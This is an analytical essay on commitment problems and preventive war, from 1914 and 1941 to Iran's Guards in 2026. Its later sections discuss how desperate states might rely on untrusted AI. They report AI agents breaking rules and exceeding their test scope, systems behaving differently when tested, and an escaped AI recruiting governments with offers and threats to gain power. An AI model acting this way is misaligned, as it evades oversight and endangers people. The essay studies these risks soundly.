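The killings may make a future army harder to break up. Syrian soldiers in December 2024 could hope that handing in their rifles would keep them safe, but officers elsewhere now know that some who did so were killed. In the calculation above, those officers would set *D* higher and stay until the regime's chances looked worse.

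### The Revolutionary Guards in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the day American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, President Trump told Iran's Revolutionary Guards, regular armed forces and police to lay down their weapons and have "complete immunity" or face "certain death", according to Fortune's *Trump urges Iranians to take over your government* (2026). He repeated the offer the next day, as Senate Democrats' *President Trump Announces an Iran Attack Update* (2026) records. On 5 March, he made it again and urged Iranian diplomats abroad to seek asylum, Iran International's *Trump urges Iran diplomats around the world to seek asylum* (2026) reports.

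The Guards answered the first offer by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Arab states that host American forces, according to Parul (2026). On 3 March, ACLED, which tracks armed conflict, found little concrete evidence of mass defections in its assessment *What will happen to the Iranian regime?* (2026). A week later the Guards declared that they would decide when the war ended. RSIS describes them as resolved to "fight to the end".

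They may have refused because they expected to share the regime's fate. Ali Ansari, a historian of Iran at the University of St Andrews, made a version of this argument to The Wall Street Journal, according to a summary of the interview by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. When the last shah fell, many of his supporters could flee to the United States or Europe. "Where are these guys going to go?" Ansari asked about the present rulers. He expected some factions of the Guards to fight on to survive. Hvylya adds that they know Iranians would find it hard to forgive them after the January crackdown. It puts the death toll at between 10,000 and 20,000, a figure outsiders cannot easily check.

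Saeid Golkar, another Iran specialist, thinks they do have places to go. He told Fox News that the most senior figures would probably head for Russia, as Assad did, and that lower ranks would more likely go to Iraq or Afghanistan, where the Guards have connections. He said many officials have already moved money abroad, although the regime's culture would treat fleeing as desertion. Golkar advises United Against Nuclear Iran, a group that campaigns against the Iranian government, so he may be inclined to think its leaders are close to fleeing. His argument is still reasonable for the top commanders, but less convincing for the hundreds of thousands of others who would depend on the goodwill of neighboring militias and governments.

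Trump's offer was too weak to show much about the Guards' motives, because even a soldier who cared only about himself might have decided to wait. Trump could promise that American forces would spare men who surrendered, and perhaps that American courts would not pursue them, but he could not promise them safety from Iranian courts or the families of people they had killed. ACLED noted that there were no plans for ground operations and no cohesive armed opposition, so it is not clear to whom a soldier could have surrendered. His commanders were nearby and could punish him for trying.

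The Guards also had little reason to think that the regime was about to fall. It survived Khamenei's death because the clerical system had already been through one change of supreme leader, in 1989. The authorities quickly set up a leadership council and later named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor. On 1 March, Ahmad Vahidi took over the Guards from a commander killed in the strikes. RSIS reports that Vahidi now appears to be Iran's de facto leader and calls the Guards the country's definitive ruling body. The Guards had good reason to stay because they were gaining power as well as avoiding punishment.

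Ansari himself did not expect the whole force to fight to the end. He described a core that may be devoted to Khamenei almost as a cult, surrounded by groups with varied views, and said the organisation was less cohesive at its edges. He predicted that some factions would split off if the bombing continued and people began to doubt that the regime could still repress the population. The same process destroyed the Syrian army, because fear keeps men together only while they expect their colleagues to stay.

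A ceasefire began on 8 April, less than six weeks after the first strikes and before anyone could see whether he was right. On 20 May, the Guards threatened to spread the war far beyond the region if the attacks resumed, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran Guards vow war will 'spread far beyond region'*. RSIS describes the truce as fragile, with Vahidi apparently opposed to the talks and President Masoud Pezeshkian reportedly unhappy with the Guards' strategy. Iranian officials deny any division. The Guards have so far kept their vow to continue after Khamenei, but that vow has not been tested in a collapsing state.

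Iran's military organisation could now make both desertion and resistance easier. To survive the loss of senior commanders, Iran has divided its territory into 31 military sectors, one for each province, and authorised mid-level commanders to act on their own. These commanders no longer need Tehran's permission to stop fighting or to continue. Limited desertions could defeat a desperate plan that requires the whole force, but they would do much less to stop one that a few committed commanders could carry out by themselves.

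## Why does a leader's safety not ease a state's fear of decline?

Even an offer that protected every officer and his family would do little to reassure a government that fears for the state itself. If its ministers expect a rival to be strong enough in ten years to dictate terms to their country, giving each of them a safe home abroad does not change that forecast. They may still decide to start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid being in a weaker position later.

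### Fear of the peace to come

Wars destroy lives and wealth, so in almost any dispute there should be a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why sensible governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason he gives is that, to get better terms, governments hide their real strength and determination, and so misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem, which made Nigeria's promise to Charles Taylor unreliable and can also ruin a bargain between states.

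Fearon argues that a declining state has more reason to fear the later peace than a later attack by its rival, though people usually suppose that fear of attack is what leads it to strike first. A rival that has grown stronger can demand more without invading, and the weaker state will give way because fighting would be worse. He illustrates this with the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had also conquered Saudi Arabia, but control of so much oil would have given it great influence over countries that needed to buy it.

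This can happen even if the rising state is neither greedy nor deceitful. In Fearon's model, both governments know each other's strength and motives perfectly, and both want to avoid the destruction of war. But the rising state will gain by breaking the agreement once it is stronger, and no court or police force above the two states can make it keep its word.

### A worked example

Suppose that two states dispute territory that yields a prize of 1 today and another prize of 1 tomorrow. The numbers are invented. One of the states is declining. If it goes to war today, it has a 0.7 chance of winning both prizes and the war costs it 0.1, so war is worth

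2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If it waits, its chance of winning a war tomorrow will be only 0.2. A war will then be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and its rival will have no reason to leave it more than that. The rival can offer at most the whole of today's prize to keep the peace, so peace is worth no more than

1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

The rival would like to prevent the war. If fighting would cost it 0.1 as well, it can expect only 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war today. Both states would do better than this war if the rival gave up all of today's prize and kept a little under 0.7 of tomorrow's. But tomorrow the rival will be able to take 0.9 instead, and both governments can see this in advance. The rival cannot make up for it with a bigger concession today, because it has already offered all of today's prize. Only a believable promise of at least 0.3 of tomorrow's prize would remove the declining state's reason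 for war.

This conclusion hardly depends on the rival being ruthless tomorrow. The rival could then get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it would never settle for less. Even if the declining state kept all the rest, it would have 0.3 and would only be indifferent between war and peace today. Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight tomorrow rather than accept less than 0.3, it would not need to fight today. But tomorrow it will be better off accepting 0.2 than fighting for 0.1, and the rival knows this.

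These calculations do not include the leader's personal fate. If a foreign government persuades him to retire, his successor will compare the same 1.3 with the same 1.1. A change of leader could prevent the war if it took long enough for the favourable moment to pass, but a government that foresaw the delay would have a reason to attack before the handover.

Several other changes would make peace the better choice.

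| What changes | War today is worth | Peace is worth at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| Chance of winning tomorrow is 0.5, not 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| Chance of winning today is 0.5, not 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Peace |
| War costs the declining state 0.5, not 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| The declining state trusts a promise of 0.4 tomorrow | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |

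When the declining state loses 0.5 by going to war, it would lose more by fighting tomorrow than it could hope to win, so its rival could then leave it nothing. It would still prefer peace today, because it would at least have today's prize.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general rule. He takes a version of Fearon's model in which the dispute continues indefinitely. War destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, and the rival's chance of winning will soon rise by Δ. A declining state that cares about the future nearly as much as the present will then prefer war if

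Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what the state loses by fighting later instead of now, and the right side is what peace saves. If war would destroy 10% of what is in dispute, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause one. If it would destroy 30%, the shift has to exceed about 43 points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough, because the chance of winning cannot change by more than 100 points.

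A state's fear of decline depends on how fast a rival gains strength as well as how much. A rival that grows slowly can keep the peace through a series of concessions, because its gains between concessions are smaller than the losses both sides avoid by not fighting. A sudden leap leaves no time for such concessions, which is why *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to a race for AI far more capable than people.

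### Which declining states fight?

The model leaves out much that governments consider, and political scientists have tried to work out when fear of decline leads to war. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) treats this fear as one of several motives that may contribute to a war. Levy expects it to be stronger if leaders foresee a faster decline, a wider eventual gap in power and a high chance of war later, and if they think they can win now with acceptable losses. The example above includes most of these conditions. Levy also considers the leaders' attitude to risk, the influence of the military, and domestic troubles that make leaders politically insecure.

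An exit guarantee does have some influence, because a government whose ministers are worried about their own future may find a preventive war more attractive. A safe retirement would remove that additional reason for war, and it might also make delay easier. Levy observes in his later commentary, *Preventive War*, that elected leaders face the political consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. A ruler with a comfortable retirement arranged could likewise leave office before the decline became his problem, but his successor would still have to face it.

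In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland gives fear of decline a much larger role. He argues that the state most likely to start a major war is the one that has the strongest military but expects to lose its lead. The danger is greatest if its leaders think the decline will be deep and cannot see how to stop it. Some earlier theorists thought that rising states start the biggest wars, to claim the status that an older power denies them, but Copeland replies that a rising state has every reason to wait because it will be able to win more easily later. If there are several great powers, a declining state needs a marked military advantage before it will take on the others, but if there are only two, it may attack even when they are roughly equal, and sometimes when it is the weaker.

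Copeland and Levy differ partly because they ask different questions, so both can be right. Copeland starts with major wars and finds a declining power behind them. He says the declining state brought on all seven of the major wars he counts before 1900. Levy asks whether fear of decline was ever enough to cause a war by itself, and he cannot think of a case.

### Germany in 1914

In 1914 Germany had the strongest army in Europe, but Russia, its large neighbour, was quickly becoming more powerful. According to Levy, Germany's military leaders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917, when Russia would have finished reforming its army and modernising its railways, they might be unable to beat Russia and France together. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had said in 1912 that he thought war was unavoidable and that it had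 better come soon.

Russia would have found it hard to reassure them. Germany's ally Austria-Hungary feared that a stronger Russia would support Slavic nationalists in the Balkans, who might break up the Austro-Hungarian empire. Fearon suggests that Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint to avert a preventive attack. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to adopt a more aggressive policy whatever it had intended, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. The promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making.

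Historians have long disputed how far this fear caused the war. The German historian Fritz Fischer held that Germany had launched a war of aggression. He denied that it was preventive because he reserved that word for wars against an enemy who really planned to attack within a few years. Levy objects that a motive depends on what the attacker believes, not on what the victim intends. He adds that the narrow definition conveniently supports Fischer's case for German guilt.

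Scholars also disagree about what German leaders wanted in July 1914. Levy, citing Fischer, writes that they wanted war with Russia but insisted on letting it mobilise first, hoping that Britain and the socialist deputies whose votes they needed for war funds would blame Russia. Fearon thinks they knowingly ran a serious risk but seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down and let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia. If he is right, fear of decline made them willing to take the risk, and war came because they misjudged Russia and Britain. In that case, clearer warnings might have prevented war that summer, though German generals would have been just as worried about 1917.

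Germany's leaders may have been worried about threats at home as well as Russia. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in the German parliament in 1912, and the historian Volker Berghahn, whom Levy quotes, describes a ruling elite haunted by "impending internal chaos and external defeat". Levy suggests that the two fears often occur together because the same economic changes can weaken a state abroad and its rulers at home. Powell describes a related mechanism in which rival groups within a country cannot trust each other to share power as their strength changes, which leads to a foreign war that a united country would have avoided.

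The motives are hard to separate, as they are in the later submarine decision. But any German chief of staff would have shared Moltke's fear of Russia, whatever his politics.

A government that fears national decline may take its greatest risk while the state is still strong and its leaders have little fear for their own lives or liberty. Nobody in the German leadership faced prison or a coup in July 1914, so an offer of exile would have seemed absurd. Wilhelm II needed a refuge only in 1918, after the gamble on war had failed.

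### Japan in 1941

Japan was much weaker than the United States when it attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Levy expects weaker states to avoid preventive wars against stronger ones because they will probably lose, but he calls Japan an important exception. In an essay printed alongside Levy's, Copeland argues that Japan's leaders expected economic and military decline because foreign trade restrictions threatened to cut Japan off from essential resources. In his view, they chose a desperate war as the lesser evil.

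Oil was the most urgent of those resources, and Japan bought most of its supply from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the sales. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Japan had about two years of oil in reserve, or less if its fleet had to fight, and it used up some of that every month it spent negotiating. Meanwhile, American shipyards were building a navy that Japan could not match.

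Japan's leaders knew their prospects were poor. At the end of July, Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that he was not sure of winning. In early September he compared Japan to a gravely ill patient for whom a dangerous operation offered some hope. At a conference on 1 November, the finance minister, Kaya Okinori, asked whether the American fleet would attack in a few years if Japan stayed at peace. Nagano said the chances were even, while Kaya doubted the fleet would attack at all. Nagano still thought fighting now would be easier than fighting in three years. Four days later, the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, warned that the armed forces would have no oil in two years and that Japan would become a third-class country if it sat still.

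These exchanges are close to what Fearon describes. Kaya did not expect an American attack, and Tojo warned about what Japan would become if it stayed at peace. A promise to resume oil sales would have been little comfort to Japan, because Washington could have stopped the sales again after Japan had given up territory to get them.

Japan's odds of winning fit the worked example less well. A declining state with a 0.3 chance of winning today would value war at only 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. It could expect 0.1 tomorrow, so a concession of 0.4 today would keep the peace. If Japan's chances were that poor, better American terms might have prevented the war without any promise about the future. On 26 November the United States offered to resume trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. Tojo had argued in October that leaving China would waste the army's sacrifices there and endanger Japan's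 hold on Manchuria and Korea. His government evidently saw little value in the American terms.

Levy suggests a psychological explanation, that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that leaders take excessive risks to keep what they have. Alternatively, Japan's rulers may have been unable to separate their country's survival from its rank. The American terms would have left Japan independent but without an empire. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow uses a data set of wars since 1648 to conclude that great and rising powers have fought for standing much more often than for security. Tojo's remark about a third-class country could support either explanation.

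Institutions and personal danger also influenced Japan's decision for war in 1941. Young naval officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932, and army rebels had killed two former prime ministers in 1936. In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), a set of reviews of a later book by Copeland, Benjamin Fordham criticises the book's claim that domestic politics rarely matters in decisions for war. He writes that Japan's leaders may not have discussed domestic pressure in 1941, but assassinations had helped determine who those leaders were. The survivors cared so much about being a great power that they began a war many of them expected to lose.

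Hirohito claimed in 1946 that blocking the decision would have led to a coup and put his own life in danger. He had an obvious reason to say this, because he wanted to avoid prosecution, but the earlier murders make it believable. Refuge abroad might have saved a frightened official from assassins, but it would not have made the army more willing to leave China.

Japan replaced its prime minister during the crisis. Konoe Fumimaro, who had wanted to continue negotiating, resigned on 16 October and went home unharmed. The emperor asked Konoe's successor, Tojo, to reconsider the question of war from the beginning. Two members of Tojo's cabinet, Kaya and the foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, doubted the case for war, but both gave way after about two weeks of review. Tojo had argued for war as Konoe's army minister, so this case can't show that any successor would have made the same decision.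 But Konoe's safe departure did not stop the move toward war, and it removed one of the more cautious men from the government.

### Great powers that declined in peace

Power shifts have led to war only sometimes, as Randall Schweller notes in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992). He finds that declining authoritarian governments have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. Declining democracies accommodated the rising power, made defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on the type of government they faced. Levy thinks it goes too far to say that democracies never start preventive wars, but he agrees that they may be more constrained.

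Studies of war can easily miss the peaceful cases. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but this doesn't show how often states declined in that period without fighting. Fordham makes a similar complaint in McAllister and colleagues about Copeland's later book, which covers crises, wars and the periods before them but omits, for example, the long period of good relations between Britain and the United States after their crisis of 1895–96 over Venezuela's border.

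Britain gave way to the United States in that crisis by accepting arbitration. In 1901 it dropped its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, and over the next few years it withdrew most of its naval forces from the Caribbean. The American economy was already larger than Britain's, and British governments could see the gap would grow.

British leaders had several reasons not to fight the United States. Canada was nearly impossible to defend, and a war would have cut off valuable trade and left Britain exposed to Germany, which was nearer and was building a fleet. They also had little to fear from staying at peace. The United States might dominate the western hemisphere, but it was unlikely to threaten Britain's independence or even most of its empire. In the terms of the worked example, British leaders expected much more than 0.1 tomorrow. Shared language and similar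 political institutions probably made this easier to believe, though they had not kept the two countries from coming close to war in 1895.

The Soviet Union is a harder case for theories of decline. It was an authoritarian state with a huge army, a failing economy and only one real rival, so both Schweller's pattern and Copeland's theory would suggest a serious risk of war. Instead, Mikhail Gorbachev, its leader from 1985, announced in 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men. He let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall in 1989, and in 1990 he agreed to a united Germany inside NATO, the American-led alliance. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

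Nuclear weapons explain much of this restraint. A war with the United States could have destroyed the Soviet Union, and Powell's rule implies that no loss of power is worth a war that destroys half of what is in dispute. They also made decline less frightening. However weak its economy became, the Soviet Union could deter an attack with its thousands of warheads, so it did not have to depend on an American promise to leave it alone. This gave it some of the security that the declining state in the example could get only from its rival's promise.

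Gorbachev also thought Soviet decline could be reversed. He expected reform and lower military spending to revive the economy, and at first many people abroad thought he might succeed. Levy expects leaders who see a power shift as temporary to be less inclined to fight. He says this was the critical factor in Britain's decision to appease Germany in the mid-1930s, because British leaders thought rearmament would restore their position. Governments that wait for a recovery can be wrong to expect one. Britain and France did not use force when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and three years later they had to fight a much stronger enemy.

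Many accounts give Gorbachev's convictions much of the credit for the peaceful Soviet retreat. He was unusual in refusing to use the army to keep eastern Europe, and a harder man might have caused a great deal of bloodshed there. But his opponents did not choose war with the West either. In August 1991 a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service detained him and declared that they were taking charge, in a coup that collapsed within three days. They wanted to stop the country from breaking apart, and they announced that they would honour its international agreements.

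## How could these fears lead someone to rely on an AI they cannot trust?

The men who detained Gorbachev had no new weapon that promised to reverse the Soviet decline. A government in a similar position today might see AI as such a weapon. So might a ruler whose capital is about to fall, or officers who expect the victors to punish them all. They could come to rely on an untrusted AI in four ways: by cutting safety work to catch up with a rival, by letting software make military or nuclear decisions, by deploying a system they know to be unreliable, or by accepting help from an AI that is acting on its own behalf. These differ greatly in the time, equipment and skill they require, and only some have a precedent.

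### Cutting safety work to catch up

Before AI developers release an advanced system, they test it for unwanted behaviour and try to train that behaviour out. A government that fears falling behind can save time by doing less of both. This is mainly an option for a major power, because it requires an AI project already close to the best in the world.

Tomasik warned in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) that hostility between states could make them take more risks in building AI. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in a collection of essays, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that competing companies already cut corners on safety. A state afraid for its survival would presumably feel more pressure to do the same than a company worried about sales.

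Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that it could make an enormous difference whether developers have two years or two months for some of this work. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expresses the same idea as a formula. After *τ* years of safety research, the chance that a system will do what its makers want is

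*π*(*τ*) = 1 − e^(−*λτ*),

where *λ* is the speed at which researchers learn. If *λ* were 0.5, one month of research would give a 4% chance of a safe system, one year 39% and five years 92%. Nobody knows the real value of *λ*, and the formula assumes that more time always makes a system safer.

Tan uses this chance in a model of two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Deploying it costs *I*. If the system is safe, it yields a prize *V*, of which the state that deployed second, or not at all, gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Deploying first is then worth

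(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and letting the rival deploy first is worth

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying is better than having no AGI only if *V* is more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which is usually much larger. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states in that range deploy even though they expect a net loss.

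Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 100, *π* is 0.6, *I* is 10, *D* is 500 and the loser gets nothing. Going first is worth −150 and going second −200, so each state tries to go first. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the values would be −350 and −400, and going first would still be better by 50. The suicide region would grow from prizes between about 17 and 350 to prizes between about 17 and 683.

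Tan concludes that a larger shared risk does not slow a race that has already started, and even a serious accident would not slow it unless governments changed the payoffs. A plain-language version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, goes further and says that the rational move is to ignore the risk. The equations do not support that, because an unsafe system wins no prize, so even a state that cared only about winning would want *π* to be high.

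The result also depends on each state being sure that its rival will deploy if it waits. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability *q*, and that if neither state deploys, both get 0. With the first set of numbers, waiting is worth −200*q*, so a state should wait unless it thinks the rival is more than 75% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, that threshold rises to 87.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter deployment, as long as the rival might hold back. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can last if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan explains that the results differ because they study the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region describes a race under way. Both models can be right, and the practical disagreement is about whether governments can still influence what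 their rivals will do.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge the argument for racing while accepting its premises. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to impose its will on all rivals for the long term. They also assume that states know this and care most about survival. They do not defend either assumption, and other researchers doubt that AI could give any state such an advantage.

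In one example, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of it and everyone will die. It also thinks that if it does not build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, and that China would then either lose control too or dominate the United States. A government that considers domination as bad as extinction will build the system, because 10% is less than 20%. The case for building would be much weaker if the government considered domination only half as bad.

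Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that states in this position should prefer mutual restraint, because a race could lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. They illustrate this with a game in which two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state in this game should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will also hold back.

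Their payoffs describe two states that would be satisfied if both held back, but a declining state might not be. If mutual restraint left it weak and getting weaker, it might value that outcome at 3 instead of 10. It should then hold back only if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If it valued mutual restraint at less than 2, it should race regardless of what it expected its rival to do. An agreement to go slowly on AI is therefore worth much less to a government that expects to keep getting weaker under it.

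It is unclear how far states are racing. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, both limited only by money and physical constraints. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If this is right, the government with the strongest reason to cut safety work to catch up has not clearly decided to do so.

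### Letting software make military decisions

A state can also let software make decisions that its officers used to make. This requires weapons that the software can control and commanders willing to connect them, but not the most advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to "weaker states that are losing ground". They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

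The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system in the early 1980s because its leaders feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to most accounts, they could switch it on in a crisis, and it would then monitor sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still communicate with the general staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the general staff, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

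The dead hand is only a partial precedent for trusting an AI with such a decision. It followed fixed rules that its designers understood, it could only retaliate, and people still had to give the final launch order. Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership did not adopt it. The system may even have made an accidental war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch at the first doubtful warning. Still, it shows that a government afraid of sudden defeat was willing to take its own leaders out of the decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

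Several governments have since given assurances that people will stay in control of nuclear launches. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect that limit. They also point out that an AI might miss things that people understand intuitively, reproduce its designers' biases, or be manipulated by an enemy. A desperate leader might accept these risks to avoid the quiet disobedience Hitler met from officials and factory managers when he ordered the destruction of Germany's industry. However, the leader could not be sure that an AI he did not trust would obey him either.

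In the war in Ukraine, battlefield pressure has had this effect on a smaller scale. Both sides jam the radio links that operators use to steer small drones, so developers have given some drones software that can keep following a target after the link fails. A person usually still chooses the target, but nobody can call the drone back during the last part of its flight.

This is good evidence that armies will accept less control over a weapon if it wouldn't work otherwise. It is much weaker evidence about losing sides, since a winning army would also want to protect its drones from jamming. The software is also narrow. If it fails, the drone misses or hits the wrong thing, which can be terrible for people nearby but doesn't give the system power over the army that launched it.

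### Deploying a system known to be unreliable

A ruler with only weeks left cannot start an AI project, but he might be able to use an existing system. He would need a copy of it, computers to run it on, access to the networks or weapons it is supposed to control, and a few people willing to switch it on. He might go ahead even if those people had good reason to doubt the system.

Capable systems with known failures of this kind already exist. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) when the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the break-in the following month. Rendall and colleagues cite these reports and an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI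 systems knowingly break rules to pursue the rewards they receive in training.

An AI can break rules to earn a reward without trying to gain power, but it could still be dangerous for an army to rely on. A system that exceeds its authorised scope and breaks into the wrong company during a test might attack the wrong country during a war. More testing would not fully establish whether the system is safe to use, since the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

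*The Suicide Region* (2025), the earlier version of Tan's paper, describes how a state might come to deploy such a system. A lagging state that learns through monitoring that its rival is about to deploy AGI may deploy its own unfinished system first, in self-defence. Better information about rivals could therefore make the last stage of a race more dangerous, even though it could calm the early stages. Tan presents this as a prediction and cites no case.

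The cancellation in Tan's model does not straightforwardly apply to this state, because it assumes that both systems are equally safe. Tan also considers a state that believes its own system is safer. That state has an extra reason to go first, worth *D*(*π*_self − *π*_rival), because it thinks it would be protecting everyone from the rival's system. For a lagging state that has cut its safety work, the same term is negative. If its system has a 40% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60% chance, with the other numbers as before, going first is worth 70 less than letting the rival win. Fear of a shared catastrophe should therefore hold the lagging state back.

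But the equations treat losing the race as getting no prize, while Tan's text describes it as the end of the loser's sovereignty. Suppose the lagging state counts its rival's success as a loss of *K*. Letting the rival go first then reduces the state's payoff by a further 0.6*K* on average, and deploying the unsafe system becomes the better choice once that exceeds 70, which happens when *K* is above about 117. That is less than a quarter of the loss of 500 from a catastrophe. A state that thinks its rival is about to win could therefore choose to deploy the unsafe system if it thinks defeat would be fairly bad, even if it thinks losing control of AI would be much worse.

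A safe exit would lower *K* only to the extent that the ruler was counting his own fate in it.

Leaders might also deploy an unreliable system without seeing it as a gamble. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control. A general who thinks the engineers are exaggerating can make this mistake whether or not he is desperate, so making him feel safer would not correct it.

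### Accepting help from an AI acting on its own account

An AI could also choose the desperate party, the reverse of the cases so far. Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) lists ways a superintelligent AI might protect itself from being shut down. It could send its source code abroad, with directions for building it, and would do best to choose governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". It would promise to help them dominate the world if they built a second version of it and gave that version access to all their strategic resources.

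Gloor gives the idea only a sentence or two, but Shulman develops it in Patel's podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He imagines an AI that has escaped its developers' control and approaches countries that are behind in AI or on bad terms with the leading powers, such as North Korea, Russia or China. It asks for server farms and for workers to build robots, and in return offers technology that would let the country catch up. To make the offer more convincing, it could hand over some things whose value the government could check immediately, and point out that another government might accept if this one refused.

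Patel replied that he could not imagine a government stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, although he could see an AI fooling one by pretending to be a criminal gang. Shulman thought there would be plenty of arguments for accepting an AI's offer. The AI could say that it had no particular wish to harm people and that treating its helpers well would take few of its resources, which might even be true. It could also threaten to kill individual leaders who refused. A host government would find it hard to protect an exiled ruler from an AI that could carry out such threats.

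His historical analogy is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Spaniards were too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone, but peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them and supplied most of the fighters. Spain gradually subjugated these allies as well. The example shows that people who hate their rulers may join a powerful newcomer without knowing what it will do afterwards. It is weak evidence of how often governments would accept such an offer from an AI, particularly since their advisers could know this history.

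An AI's promise to its government ally would create a commitment problem like the one Fearon describes between a declining state and a rising one. At first the AI would need the government's computers and protection. Once it had enough power of its own, it would no longer need to keep its word, and nobody could force it to. Even if its early help proved that it was capable, the government still would not know whether it would stay loyal.

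The risk of later betrayal by an AI should matter more to some governments than to others. A country that fears decline over ten years has a lot to lose by relying on an AI that may take over in five. A ruler who expects his enemies to kill him next month has much less to lose, at least if he cares only about himself. But he also has the least to offer the AI, because running the largest systems takes many specialised chips and a steady supply of electricity, which are hard to provide in a besieged capital. Gloor's scenario therefore seems to fit a poor, isolated and fairly stable state better than one close to collapse.

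An AI still running on servers elsewhere might not need a data centre from its ally. Shulman mentions that it could use cyber attacks to disable the forces of countries that refused to cooperate. A cornered ruler would then have little to offer beyond permission and perhaps some passwords. Desperation would matter most in this case, but the AI would also have to want something the ruler still has.

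No losing side is publicly known to have enlisted an AI it believed to be disloyal. A government that did so would have good reason to hide it, but the scenario remains conjecture. It requires an AI that can escape, keep itself running and bargain with governments to pursue its own aims. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got out of a test environment, but no public evidence suggests that they sought human allies. Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to develop such aims. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

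### Would a declining power attack its rival instead?

A state that expects a rival to win the race could also start a preventive war to stop it, for much the same reasons as Germany in 1914. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that were behind regularly went to war. They think a limited attack on data centres or chip factories might look less dangerous to such a state than waiting. Players do not face the consequences of a real war, though, so the game is better evidence of what people consider logical than of what governments would do.

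Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive attack is likely. Policymakers may not believe in superintelligence strongly enough to go to war over it. An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's programme. And the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. For this last point they cite a working paper on the risks of preventive attack from RAND, an American research institute. But their confidence is limited, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

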